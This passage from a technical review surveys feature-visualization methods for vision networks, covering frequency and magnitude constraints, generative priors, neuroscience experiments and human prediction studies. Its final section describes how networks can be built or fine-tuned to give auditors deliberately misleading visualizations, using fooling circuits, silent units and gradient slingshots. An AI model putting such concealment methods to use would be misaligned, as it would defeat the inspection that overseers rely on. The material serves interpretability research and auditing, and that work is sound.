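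Frequency coordinates are still in use, sometimes with further restrictions. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) visualizes a model of brain responses by optimizing frequencies on a 64 by 64 grid and expanding the result to 256 by 256 pixels. This removes nearly all detail finer than the small grid can hold, so the visualization for a region that preferred such detail would have to show something else. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies random shifts, rotations, scaling and total variation to the compressed images inside an image generator. Optimizing these compressed images requires two more penalties to keep the generator's output within range.

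### Asking for several different images

A single visualization may show only one of the things that excite a unit. To find others, Olah and colleagues optimize several images together and reward them for being different. For each image they compute

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p and the sum runs over all positions. G records which channels are active in the same places, but not where those places are. The diversity term penalises the cosine similarity between the G tables of each pair of images, so moving the same parts around earns little reward.

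The diversity term changed how Olah and colleagues interpreted unit 143 in layer "mixed4a" of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The ordinary visualization showed eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the term was added, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture, and photographs broadly supported this. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

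The missing eyes are informative only if the images without them still excite the unit strongly. Features that the diversity term adds need more caution, because the pressure to be different can introduce unrelated details. Olah and colleagues give eyes as an example. They also found a unit whose varied images included cats, foxes and cars, which no single description would have covered. Photographs are a useful check in such cases because the diversity term did not shape them.

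### Fixing the strength of every frequency

On newer networks, frequency coordinates often fail to keep out the noise. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that visualizations of a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, had on average much more energy in fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. The transformer result suggests that making fine waves slow to change may only delay the noise.

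Their method, MACO, replaces this preference with a limit. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and optimizes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

Here r contains the fixed magnitudes, φ contains the adjustable phases, and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so adjusting only the phases can still produce images of many different things.

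Fixing the magnitudes to the average spectrum, as MACO does, excludes plain grey images, evenly striped ones, and any image with more or less overall contrast than that spectrum allows. If a unit responds most strongly to even stripes, the optimizer must still include all the other waves at their fixed strengths and can only change their phases. MACO can hide some of the resulting clutter with a transparency mask, which fades out areas where the gradient was small during the search. Unnatural images are still possible, since random phases with the same magnitudes give a cloudy texture and not a photograph. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to picture the neurons behind a classification, says that it keeps images within the natural image distribution, but fixed magnitudes alone cannot guarantee this.

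Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the frequency method of Olah and colleagues on 500 classes and three networks. One measure was FID, a distance between the features of generated and real images, where lower is better. MACO scored 231 on FlexiViT, 242 on ViT and 313 on ResNetV2, while the frequency method scored 250, 258 and 318. They also ran six other classifiers on the images. Depending on the pair of networks, these assigned the intended label to 48 to 97 per cent of the MACO images and 20 to 64 per cent of the frequency method's images.

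FID favours images that resemble photographs, and MACO builds in part of that resemblance. When other classifiers agree on an image, that shows it is not just noise tailored to one network. But scoring by agreement also penalises an accurate picture of something only one network has learned, so it is a poor measure of whether a visualization is model-sensitive. People who saw MACO images predicted the networks' preferences better than people who saw no images, which is stronger evidence that the images are informative.

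Fel and colleagues also measured how strongly the images activated FlexiViT's class outputs. Removing MACO's random crops and added noise raised the average activation from 5.05 to 11.7, while FID worsened from 208 to 324. The frequency method without any transformations reached 12.4. The transformations lowered the activation far more than the fixed magnitudes did. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need an unnatural spectrum, particularly if the network relies on a spurious feature.

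### Matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of activations in a set of reference images, usually 50, instead of maximizing an activation. It records each channel's activations at several layers for these images, then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and takes the squared differences between values of the same rank. For a class, the references are random training photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most, and the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron.

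This disfavours anything that would be unusual among the references. An image full of dogs' ears has too many high values in the channel for ears, even if each ear excites the target unit. But sorting discards the positions of the values, so within any one layer the parts could be in the wrong places without being penalised. VITAL does have trouble with objects whose parts have a complex spatial arrangement, such as an ambulance, though the other methods do too.

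Görgün and colleagues tested the images in several ways, including with CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. They also included DeepInversion, an older method that maximises the class output while matching feature statistics. The results for ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier, were:

| Method | ResNet50 gives intended label | CLIP gives intended label | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
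| Frequency coordinates | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |

CLIP labelled 69.1 per cent of real photographs correctly, so VITAL's images are nearly as recognizable as photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of VITAL images were also closer to the true class than their descriptions of MACO or DeepInversion images.

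MACO's score in this table is surprisingly low, given that other classifiers usually recognized its images in the tests by Fel and colleagues. The results are not directly comparable because the networks and settings differ, and settings matter a great deal. When Görgün and colleagues enlarged the MACO images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the share that ResNet50 labelled as intended fell from 29.4 to 2.1 per cent, although they found the larger images easier for people to read. In their tests of 90 inner neurons, images from MACO and from frequency coordinates activated the neurons less, on average, than the 50 photographs that activated them most, so those searches must have ended far below the maximum.

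A recognizable VITAL image is weaker evidence about a class output than it appears. The standard version's loss compares only layers before the output, so the class enters through the choice of photographs. If we exchanged the final weights for "tiger" and "hamburger", ResNet50 would swap the two labels, but VITAL would still produce a tiger from the tiger photographs. The images do depend on what the earlier layers represent. A variant also takes the output into account by weighting activations by their relevance to the class. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, this variant shows mainly the cap, while the standard version shows more of the mushroom.

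Görgün and colleagues also put photographs from outside the class into the reference set. With 20 such images, the share of visualizations that CLIP labelled correctly fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, and FID rose from 59 to 113. ResNet50 still gave 99.9 per cent of the visualizations their intended label. The network and the class stayed the same, so the change in the visualizations came entirely from the references, and ResNet50's labels did not reflect it.

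### Starting from a photograph

A search can also use a single photograph as its starting point and try to stay near it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a search of this kind, meant to show what a unit responds to in a particular image. In frequency coordinates, it maximises

f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where x₀ is the photograph, h gives the activations of a chosen layer, and τ is the same random transformation for both images. The photograph thus supplies both the start and the centre of the penalty. With a very large λ, nothing visible changes. With a very small one, the search may alter the whole picture.

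The layer in which the penalty measures distance matters as much as λ. If the penalty measures distance in pixels, faint patterns spread across the background, because pixel distance doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged. Take two plain grey images with brightness 0.50 and 0.52, and a third with alternating stripes of the two shades. The root-mean-square pixel difference between the plain images is 0.02, but the striped image differs from each by only 0.014. People see the striped image as the odd one out, and early layers of the network also separate it clearly from the other two. Measuring distance in an early layer therefore discourages faint stripes and concentrates the changes on the relevant objects. Measuring it in a very late layer lets new, distorted features appear all over the image.

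Coordinates still matter when optimization starts from a photograph. On InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the researchers found that pixel coordinates still produced noise, while frequency coordinates and MACO made recognisable changes. They adapted MACO to keep the starting photograph's magnitudes, but found its images slightly noisier and lower in contrast, and they recommend ordinary frequency coordinates for most purposes.

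The choice of target can mislead even when the image looks natural. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and maximised "schoolbus", one of its lowest-scoring classes. The search added features of a bus, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana. A photograph that already shows a feature clearly may hardly change, while one without it may change a lot. The researchers therefore add a mask that shows the changes only where a separate method finds that the original photograph activated the feature.

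They also checked whether the network processes the altered images as it does natural ones. They accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs towards their own classes and compared the activations at each layer with those of other photographs of the same class. With a suitable λ, the altered images' activations were closer to those of the photographs than the photographs' activations were to one another. This is partly by design, since each search started from a photograph of the class and the penalty kept the activations at an early layer close to that photograph's. Without the penalty, the images' activations drifted away from those of natural photographs.

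To test whether the method's results depend on the model's learned weights, the researchers replaced the weights of more and more layers with random ones. The method's changes to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, soon stopped resembling the target class. Once enough layers were randomized, the photograph hardly changed, because λ stayed the same and the penalty came to outweigh the activation. An unchanged photograph can mean either that the feature is already fully present or that λ is too large. The useful range of λ was similar for different images in the same network but differed considerably between InceptionV1 and VGG11, so a comparison of two networks should set λ separately for each.

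## What does a generative model add to the picture?

An image generator trained on photographs can replace hand-designed penalties, since its images usually look realistic. But a realistic result is then no evidence that the unit responds to realistic things, because the search would return a realistic image for almost any unit.

### Searching a generator's code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, search over a code y, which a generator G turns into an image. They maximise

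a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where a is the unit's activation and λ is 0.005. They also keep each entry of y within a range based on the codes of real photographs.

The code represents the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, and the generator has learned to reconstruct photographs from them. When Nguyen and colleagues used generators trained on earlier layers, the search typically returned many repeated fragments instead of one coherent object. They suggest that each entry of an early code controls only a small patch, so the optimizer has to coordinate the patches with nothing to indicate whether the picture should contain one robin or four. Repetition in such an image may therefore come from the code rather than the unit.

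They chose the number of steps, the learning rate and λ to get the best images. They found no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit.

A better test is to keep the generator fixed and change the unit. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. They cut the copied images into quarters and shuffled them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. With the same generator, the units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while the units for ordinary classes often produced coherent, natural-looking objects. So the generator was not the only source of these properties. The images also changed as a network learned. Early in training, the unit for "swimming trunks" produced people against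 a blue ocean, and it produced the garment itself only after about 300,000 updates.

These alterations were large and affected every image in a class, so the tests are weaker evidence about single details. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image made for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator was trained on photographs in which mowers usually stand on grass, so it may add grass to any mower it generates.

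Missing details are ambiguous too, because either the network or the generator may be responsible. The search often returned patches of fur instead of whole dogs, and school buses at the edge of the picture. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views of five classes into classes of their own and trained a new network. For the new "school bus" unit, the search produced whole buses with wheels and windows, so the generator could draw them. Only 2 per cent of the original school bus photographs had shown such a view. For human and animal faces, however, the generator was probably responsible, since it drew them badly even where an older method with hand-designed penalties succeeded.

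Image quality also fell for GoogLeNet and fell further for ResNet, whose design is less like CaffeNet's. The generator may suit ResNet less well, so the worse images don't necessarily mean that ResNet learned vaguer features. Nguyen and colleagues mention another possible cause, that gradients may weaken as they pass through a deeper network.

### The closest distribution to natural images

Zhou and colleagues treat the explanation of a unit as a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. They look for the distribution q that has an average activation of at least m and is otherwise as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

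KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The solution is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β s(x)) over natural images and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that log(q_β/p) equals βs − log Z. For any distribution q, it follows that

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β E_q[s] − log Z

If q meets the target, its average activation E_q[s] is at least m, so KL(q‖p) is at least βm − log Z. If we choose β so that the average activation of q_β is exactly m, then q_β is the only distribution that reaches this lower bound, because KL(q‖q_β) is zero only when q equals q_β.

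The number β sets how strongly activation counts. At β = 0, the result is p. If one image activates the unit by 1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is exp(β) times what it is under p. The average activation grows with β, so a simple numerical search can find the β that gives any achievable target. As β grows without limit, the distribution concentrates on the images with the highest activation, which is the same as ordinary maximization.

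Suppose that 90 per cent of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 5 and 1 per cent give 10. A hard threshold that keeps only images with activations of 5 or more gives an average activation of 5.5, and nine in ten of the images it keeps have an activation of 5. The tilted distribution with the same average has β = 0.48 and puts 29, 32 and 39 per cent of its probability on activations of 0, 5 and 10. Its divergence from p is 1.51, against 2.30 for the hard threshold, but 29 per cent of its images do not activate the unit. Tilting controls only the average activation, so a researcher who looks at a few samples should check the activation of each.

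Zhou and colleagues used their two-dimensional toy problem to measure two other differences between the rules. Here, distance from p means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of points. The last two columns give the share of the probability above the threshold that lies within 0.05 of the threshold.

| Average activation | Distance from p, hard | Distance from p, tilted | Just above threshold, hard | Just above threshold, tilted |
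|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 1.03% | 1.01% |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 1.40% | 1.04% |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 1.86% | 0.83% |

The tilted distribution stays closer to p than the hard-threshold distribution does at every level. The bias toward barely activating examples is nearly the same for both at level 5, but at level 7 it is more than twice as large under the hard threshold.

A penalised search fits the same scheme. Maximizing s(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so the regularizer acts as a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). The most probable image can look quite different from a typical sample. If 155,000 pixel values vary independently around mid-grey with a normal distribution, the most probable image is plain grey, but practically every sample is static. The most probable point also depends on the choice of coordinates.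 Drawing samples from the tilted distribution avoids both problems.

### Sampling images for DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step the model predicts the finished image. Their method, EnergyDPS, computes the gradient of the unit's activation on this prediction and shifts the unfinished image along that gradient, in proportion to β. They also switch the gradient off when the activation exceeds a cap, so the samples only approximate the tilted distribution.

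They tested the method on features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder extracted from one layer of DINOv3, a large vision network. Each feature has an activation at every position in the image, and they defined s as 0.3 times the maximum plus 0.7 times the average of the positive activations. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts a soft prompt for a text-to-image diffusion model. For 100 random features, they tuned the methods to reach similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. They measured image quality with two automatic metrics, QualiCLIP and NRQM, and asked four people to rate from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept.

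| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Average rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS, trained on ImageNet | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 |
| EnergyDPS, trained on faces only | 0.48 | 6.74 | Not tested |

The ratings here average all four raters, whereas the paper's headline figures match the average of the first three. The raters disagreed widely about MACO. One gave it 2.77, close to the 2.90 they gave EnergyDPS, while another gave it 1.02. The ratings measure only whether the images seem to share a concept, not whether the feature responds to it.

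For the last row, Zhou and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 pictures of faces. The scores fell, and the researchers conclude that a narrow prior can distort explanations. But the face-trained version still scored higher than MACO on both measures. These measures reward images that look good, so they can't be used to judge whether a prior suits the features.

### What still comes from the prior

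The formula makes the role of the prior explicit but does not remove it. Dividing q_β(x) by p(x) leaves exp(β s(x))/Z, which depends on the image only through its activation. The unit therefore determines how much more or less common an image becomes than it was under p. If p assigns zero probability to images of uniform stripes, no value of β will produce them, however strongly they excite the unit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the model relies on.

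One way to use the formula is to compare samples drawn with and without guidance. If half the images in each set contain grass, its presence in the guided set isn't evidence that the unit prefers it. If grass is much more common with guidance, the unit may respond to grass or, as in dataset search, to something that usually appears with it.

Images that activate a feature about equally can show very different things. Zhou and colleagues kept a feature's activation nearly constant, between about 16 and 18, while rewarding images for matching a written description of a great white shark. As the match improved, the content of the images changed markedly. A prior that happened to favour sharks could have a similar effect even if nobody asked for sharks.

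The target activation level also affects what the samples show. For another feature, samples with low activation showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, while samples with high activation consistently showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. A researcher who looked only at the high-activation samples would call this feature a ball detector and overlook the court.

### Searching through words

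*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to images generated from a short sentence. BERT receives a soft prompt followed by a sentence with some words fixed and others blank. It fills in the blanks, Stable Diffusion (a text-to-image diffusion model) generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier under study processes the image. The optimizer adjusts only the soft prompt, using the gradient of the classifier's activation passed back through the whole chain. Another model then describes the images and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

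The gradient was too weak to train the soft prompt reliably, so Carnemolla and colleagues kept track of the word with the best average result for each blank and rewarded BERT for predicting it again. This helps the search converge, but it may also favour a word that did well early.

This search returns readable words, so it suits associations that have a name, such as a link between a kind of bird and water in the background. It is less suited to a curve or texture that no short phrase describes. This fits the results of a study in which 100 participants compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with photographs on which heatmaps marked the regions important to the classifier. Participants more often saw similar meaning or context in DEXTER's images, and similar shape, texture or colour in DiffExplainer's.

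Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns. Its best activation was 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. They attribute this to the limits of language. DiffExplainer also generates images with Stable Diffusion and reached a high activation, so the image generator was not the obstacle. Either no suitable words exist or the optimizer failed to find them, and a test on a single feature cannot show which.

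### Starting from a steered image

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* describes latent visualization by optimization, a method for studying features inside Stable Diffusion itself. The researchers first steer the model by adding the feature's direction to a layer's activations while it generates an image. They then convert this image to the compressed form the model works in and run 100 steps of gradient ascent on the feature's activation. Because a feature can play different roles at different stages of noise removal, they repeat the search for up to three stages.

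The starting image is essential, since all twelve features and channels tested ended in noise when the process started from random noise instead. Steering with the feature produces the starting image, so an object in the final picture may be left over from that image. For a feature that seemed to respond to human figures, one of the three stages produced plain images that resembled the steered ones. The random seed can also supply content. At a low steering strength, one channel seemed to produce a house, but the same shape appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed.

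The most convincing case is a feature whose visualizations showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every stage tested and for different seeds. Steering alone had produced grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal, so the diagonal was not left over from steering. The training images that activated the feature had no common object or texture, but they shared a diagonal composition, which is easy to miss unless you are looking for it. Text prompts would also have been a poor way to find this feature, because they usually name things rather than describe how they are arranged.

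Only the starting image and a few penalties limit this search, which uses no explicit distribution of natural images. The diagonal strokes reached an activation of 10.6, while the highest activation during normal use was between 3 and 4. The strokes show what activates the feature far above its usual range, and confirming that the same pattern matters within that range requires the training images.

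### Showing the images to real neurons

Neuroscientists use the same kind of search to find what excites neurons in the brain. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed generated images to awake macaques, recorded how fast neurons in the visual cortex fired, and used a genetic algorithm to choose the next images based on the firing rates. The final images excited the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did, so the generator could reach strong stimuli that a search through photographs had missed. A generator still makes some images easier to reach than others, although Ponce and colleagues describe the approach as avoiding assumptions about features or semantic categories.

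In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues trained a network to predict the recorded responses of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, searched for images that excited the network, and showed these to the same mice. Such a network learns mostly from photographs. A recent study of this type, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), used 5,100 of them. The network's predictions for synthetic images are therefore extrapolations, and showing the images to the mice tests them, because a pattern that exploits the network's errors should fail to excite the real neuron.

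In an earlier version of the mouse study, Froudarakis, Tolias and colleagues (2018) found that the images drove their target neurons significantly better than the best stimuli from linear methods. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that some of the images were checkerboards or sharp corners, whereas the standard account of these neurons had predicted simple edges. The firing rates do not show whether these images were the best possible stimuli, or how much of their appearance reflects the neurons' preferences rather than the search method.

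Separating them requires running searches with different priors on the same neurons. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran such an experiment on two macaques. One search used the generator of Nguyen and colleagues, which tends to produce textures when neural responses guide it. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic objects for almost any input. In each session, Wang and Ponce chose one recording site, which usually picked up several neurons, and alternated between images from the two searches. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its initial level.

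They recorded from V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), three brain areas that visual signals reach in that order. The firing rates below come from sessions in which both searches succeeded under a slightly looser criterion, and are fractions of each session's highest average rate.

| Area | Texture search succeeded | Object search succeeded | Final rate, texture | Final rate, object |
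|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Too few sessions | Too few sessions |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In V1, searches with the object generator never found images that excited the sites more strongly, although searches with the texture generator always did. In V4, using the object generator instead of the texture generator lowered the final rate by about 13 per cent. This figure understates the difference because it excludes the sessions in which the object search failed. In PIT, the choice of generator made no measurable difference to the final rate.

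The two generators' images for PIT still looked very different. For one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator, BigGAN, produced a bird-like creature on grass. The site fired about equally for both. The bird's neck had a similar curve, so the site probably responds to something like the curve, with BigGAN supplying the rest of the bird and the grass. A generator's prior can therefore have a large influence on the picture even when firing rates are equal. Equal rates mean only that the neurons did not distinguish between what the two priors added, on average, from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. Within that period, texture images excited PIT more at first, and object images excited it more from about 110 milliseconds onward.

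The evidence for shared local features is statistically clear but weak. Wang and Ponce estimated which features in each image best predicted a site's firing and compared the results from the two searches. The median correlation was 0.13 for the same site and close to zero for different sites. On a measure of overall similarity, image pairs from the same site scored 0.414 and pairs from different sites scored 0.397. Most of what a viewer sees in these images is therefore not specific to the site that guided the search.

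The experiment doesn't show how much of the result is due to the prior, because the two generators differ not only in their preference for textures or objects but also in design, training objective and latent codes, which Wang and Ponce did not test separately. Difficulty in steering BigGAN would not by itself explain why its disadvantage disappeared in PIT. In artificial networks, the disadvantage never fully disappeared. The texture generator produced higher activations in every layer they tested, including the object classification layer, so a comparison of generators on brain data may not apply to the networks that interpretability researchers study.

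## Do feature visualizations predict responses to ordinary images?

Feature visualizations help people predict which photographs will strongly activate a unit, but example photographs have helped them at least as much. A unit's behaviour at its highest activations may not reveal much about its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers have built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

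### What people can predict

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested Olah and colleagues' visualizations of GoogLeNet channels. Ten participants looked at nine images that excited a channel strongly and nine that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range of responses, which made the task as easy as possible. Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with visualizations as examples, 92 per cent with photographs, and close to the 50 per cent expected by chance with no examples. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72 per cent for visualizations and 91 per cent for photographs, and experts did no better than lay people.

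Example photographs may have an unfair advantage over feature visualizations, because the images to be judged are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural images, so a useful explanation has to work for those images.

A later experiment makes it harder to succeed by matching the general look of the images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that would excite the channel more. Both copies show the same scene, so choosing correctly depends on knowing which part of it the channel responds to. Visualizations should help with this, since their supposed advantage is that they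 separate what excites a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it.

Accuracy was 67 per cent with visualizations, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs and other kinds of example, and 60 per cent with no examples. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave about 63 per cent. The patches all had the same size and shape, so they often could not cover the relevant feature exactly. A more precise test might show a larger benefit.

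In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of task with 767 units from nine networks. Accuracy with example photographs was around 80 per cent, and photographs beat visualizations in every network where they tested both. They then made the task slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by choosing test photographs near the 99th percentile of activation and near the corresponding low end, instead of at the extremes. Accuracy fell close to chance with visualizations and dropped sharply with photographs, so people learned little from either kind of example about how a unit behaves away from its extremes.

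Some of the weakness may come from the search. Researchers had developed its settings mostly on GoogLeNet, and the 2023 study adjusted only the two most important ones for each network, the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term. The network also matters. Visualizations of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples helped people considerably more than those of an ordinary one, though still less than photographs did.

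### Do visualizations and photographs take the same route?

These results may arise because a visualization excites a unit by a different route through the network than a photograph does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for such a difference in an unmodified Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They used its output units because the class each one should detect is known.

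They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. For every layer, they then measured how similar the activations were for pairs of images, using a rank correlation. This is high when the same activations are large and the same ones are small for both images. They compared three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class, with average correlation r_same
- two photographs of different classes, with average correlation r_diff
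- a visualization and a photograph of the same class, with average correlation r_vis

The raw correlations are hard to compare across layers, so they rescaled them:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The score is 1 if a visualization of "airplane" resembles photographs of airplanes as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a cat does. The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

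Any unfamiliar image might score low, so the researchers also computed the baselines for photographs from two other collections. One of these, NINCO, contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same NINCO class still resembled one another more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The unfamiliarity of a new kind of object is therefore not enough to explain the visualizations' low scores, although visualizations may be much stranger than anything in NINCO.

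The layout of the images could also lower the score. The correlation compares all the activations in a layer position by position, and photographs of one class often have a similar layout, with the object near the middle. A visualization with several dogs' heads in odd places would score badly even if it activated the right channels. Averaging each channel over the whole image before comparing would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

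A high score would not show that a visualization is informative either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass but whose visualization shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The network would process this image much like a photograph, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows. The photographs that excite a unit most would also score high automatically, because they are photographs.

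Newer methods can produce visualizations whose activations are closer to those of photographs. Görgün and colleagues mapped images of five dog breeds by their activations in the layer just before ResNet50's output. Images from searches over frequencies clustered together, far from any real photographs, while VITAL's appeared in the middle of the photographs of the right breed. But VITAL works by matching the activations of photographs, including those in late layers, so this closeness is partly by design. The map also covers only one late layer, whereas the largest gap in Inception-V1 was in earlier layers. DeepInversion's images also appeared among the right photographs, although the dogs in them were hard to recognize.

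*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives more direct evidence of two routes. Its method starts from a white canvas and changes a small number of pixels until an image network represents the result much as it represents a chosen target. To a person, the result looks nothing like the target. The researchers then gradually blended this image into a photograph of the target. Similarity to the target often fell sharply during the blend and recovered only when the photograph dominated. It should have stayed high throughout if the first image were a faint or partial version of the photograph. A blend of two ordinary photographs might also dip in the middle, so the size of the drop is most informative when compared with such blends.

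### Networks that give misleading visualizations

If a network can process visualizations and photographs differently, someone can exploit this to control what the visualizations show. Geirhos and colleagues did so with a "fooling circuit" of six units. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They wanted a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a donut when somebody visualizes it. The circuit works as follows:

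1. A small added network, E, classifies the input. It outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization, finished or unfinished.
2. Unit B computes max(0, D − kE), where k is a constant larger than any activation of D or F.
3. Unit C computes max(0, F + kE − k).
4. Unit A adds B and C.

With k = 100, and an image for which D is 30 and F is 20, the activations are:

| Output of E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
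| 0 (visualization) | 30 | 0 | 30, the same as D |
| 1 (photograph) | 0 | 20 | 20, the same as F |

A search that starts from random noise begins with E = 0. Each step then follows the gradient of D, and the image never comes to look like a photograph, so E stays at 0. The researchers trained E on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of visualization searches. E classified 99.49 per cent of unseen images correctly.

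They then added such a circuit for every output unit of Inception-V1, so that each unit produced the visualization of a different class. The network's top-1 accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. They could also make a unit produce the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contains the picture. Switching off the random transformations in the search changed the visualizations substantially, but E still detected them just as reliably.

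An auditor who inspects the network's structure could notice the extra classifier. The original units D and F also keep their own visualizations, so the deception affects only someone who looks at A.

The second method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that visualizations usually excite units far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added to each unit's output y a second term,

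y + max(0, z + b)

where z comes from a new filter that combines the unit's original weights with a strong pattern of the researchers' choice. They made b so negative that the second term was zero for natural images. It is a "silent unit", one that never becomes active on the training photographs. As a search raises the activation beyond the natural range, the silent unit switches on, and its pattern soon dominates the gradient.

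With this method, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the search once the activation reaches a chosen level might avoid the silent units. An adversary who knew about that limit could adapt the method in response.

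Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar effect without adding anything to the network. They fine-tuned its existing weights, which leaves no extra parts for an auditor to find. Let q be the numbers that the search adjusts, such as frequencies, and q* the values that describe a target image. They trained the unit so that, in the region between the usual starting points and the target, its activation is approximately

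a(q) = c − (γ/2)‖q − q*‖²

where c and γ are constants. The gradient is then γ(q* − q), which points straight at the target from everywhere in the region. With step size ε, each step of plain gradient ascent covers a fraction εγ of the remaining distance. A second part of the training objective keeps the activations for ordinary images close to their original values.

A ResNet-50 was fine-tuned to make the visualization of its "wolf spider" unit resemble a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The resulting visualization showed the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the composition of the photograph. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13 to 75.13 per cent, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. Large networks were easier to manipulate. Among classifiers for small images, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points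 of accuracy, while the widest lost 2 to 5.

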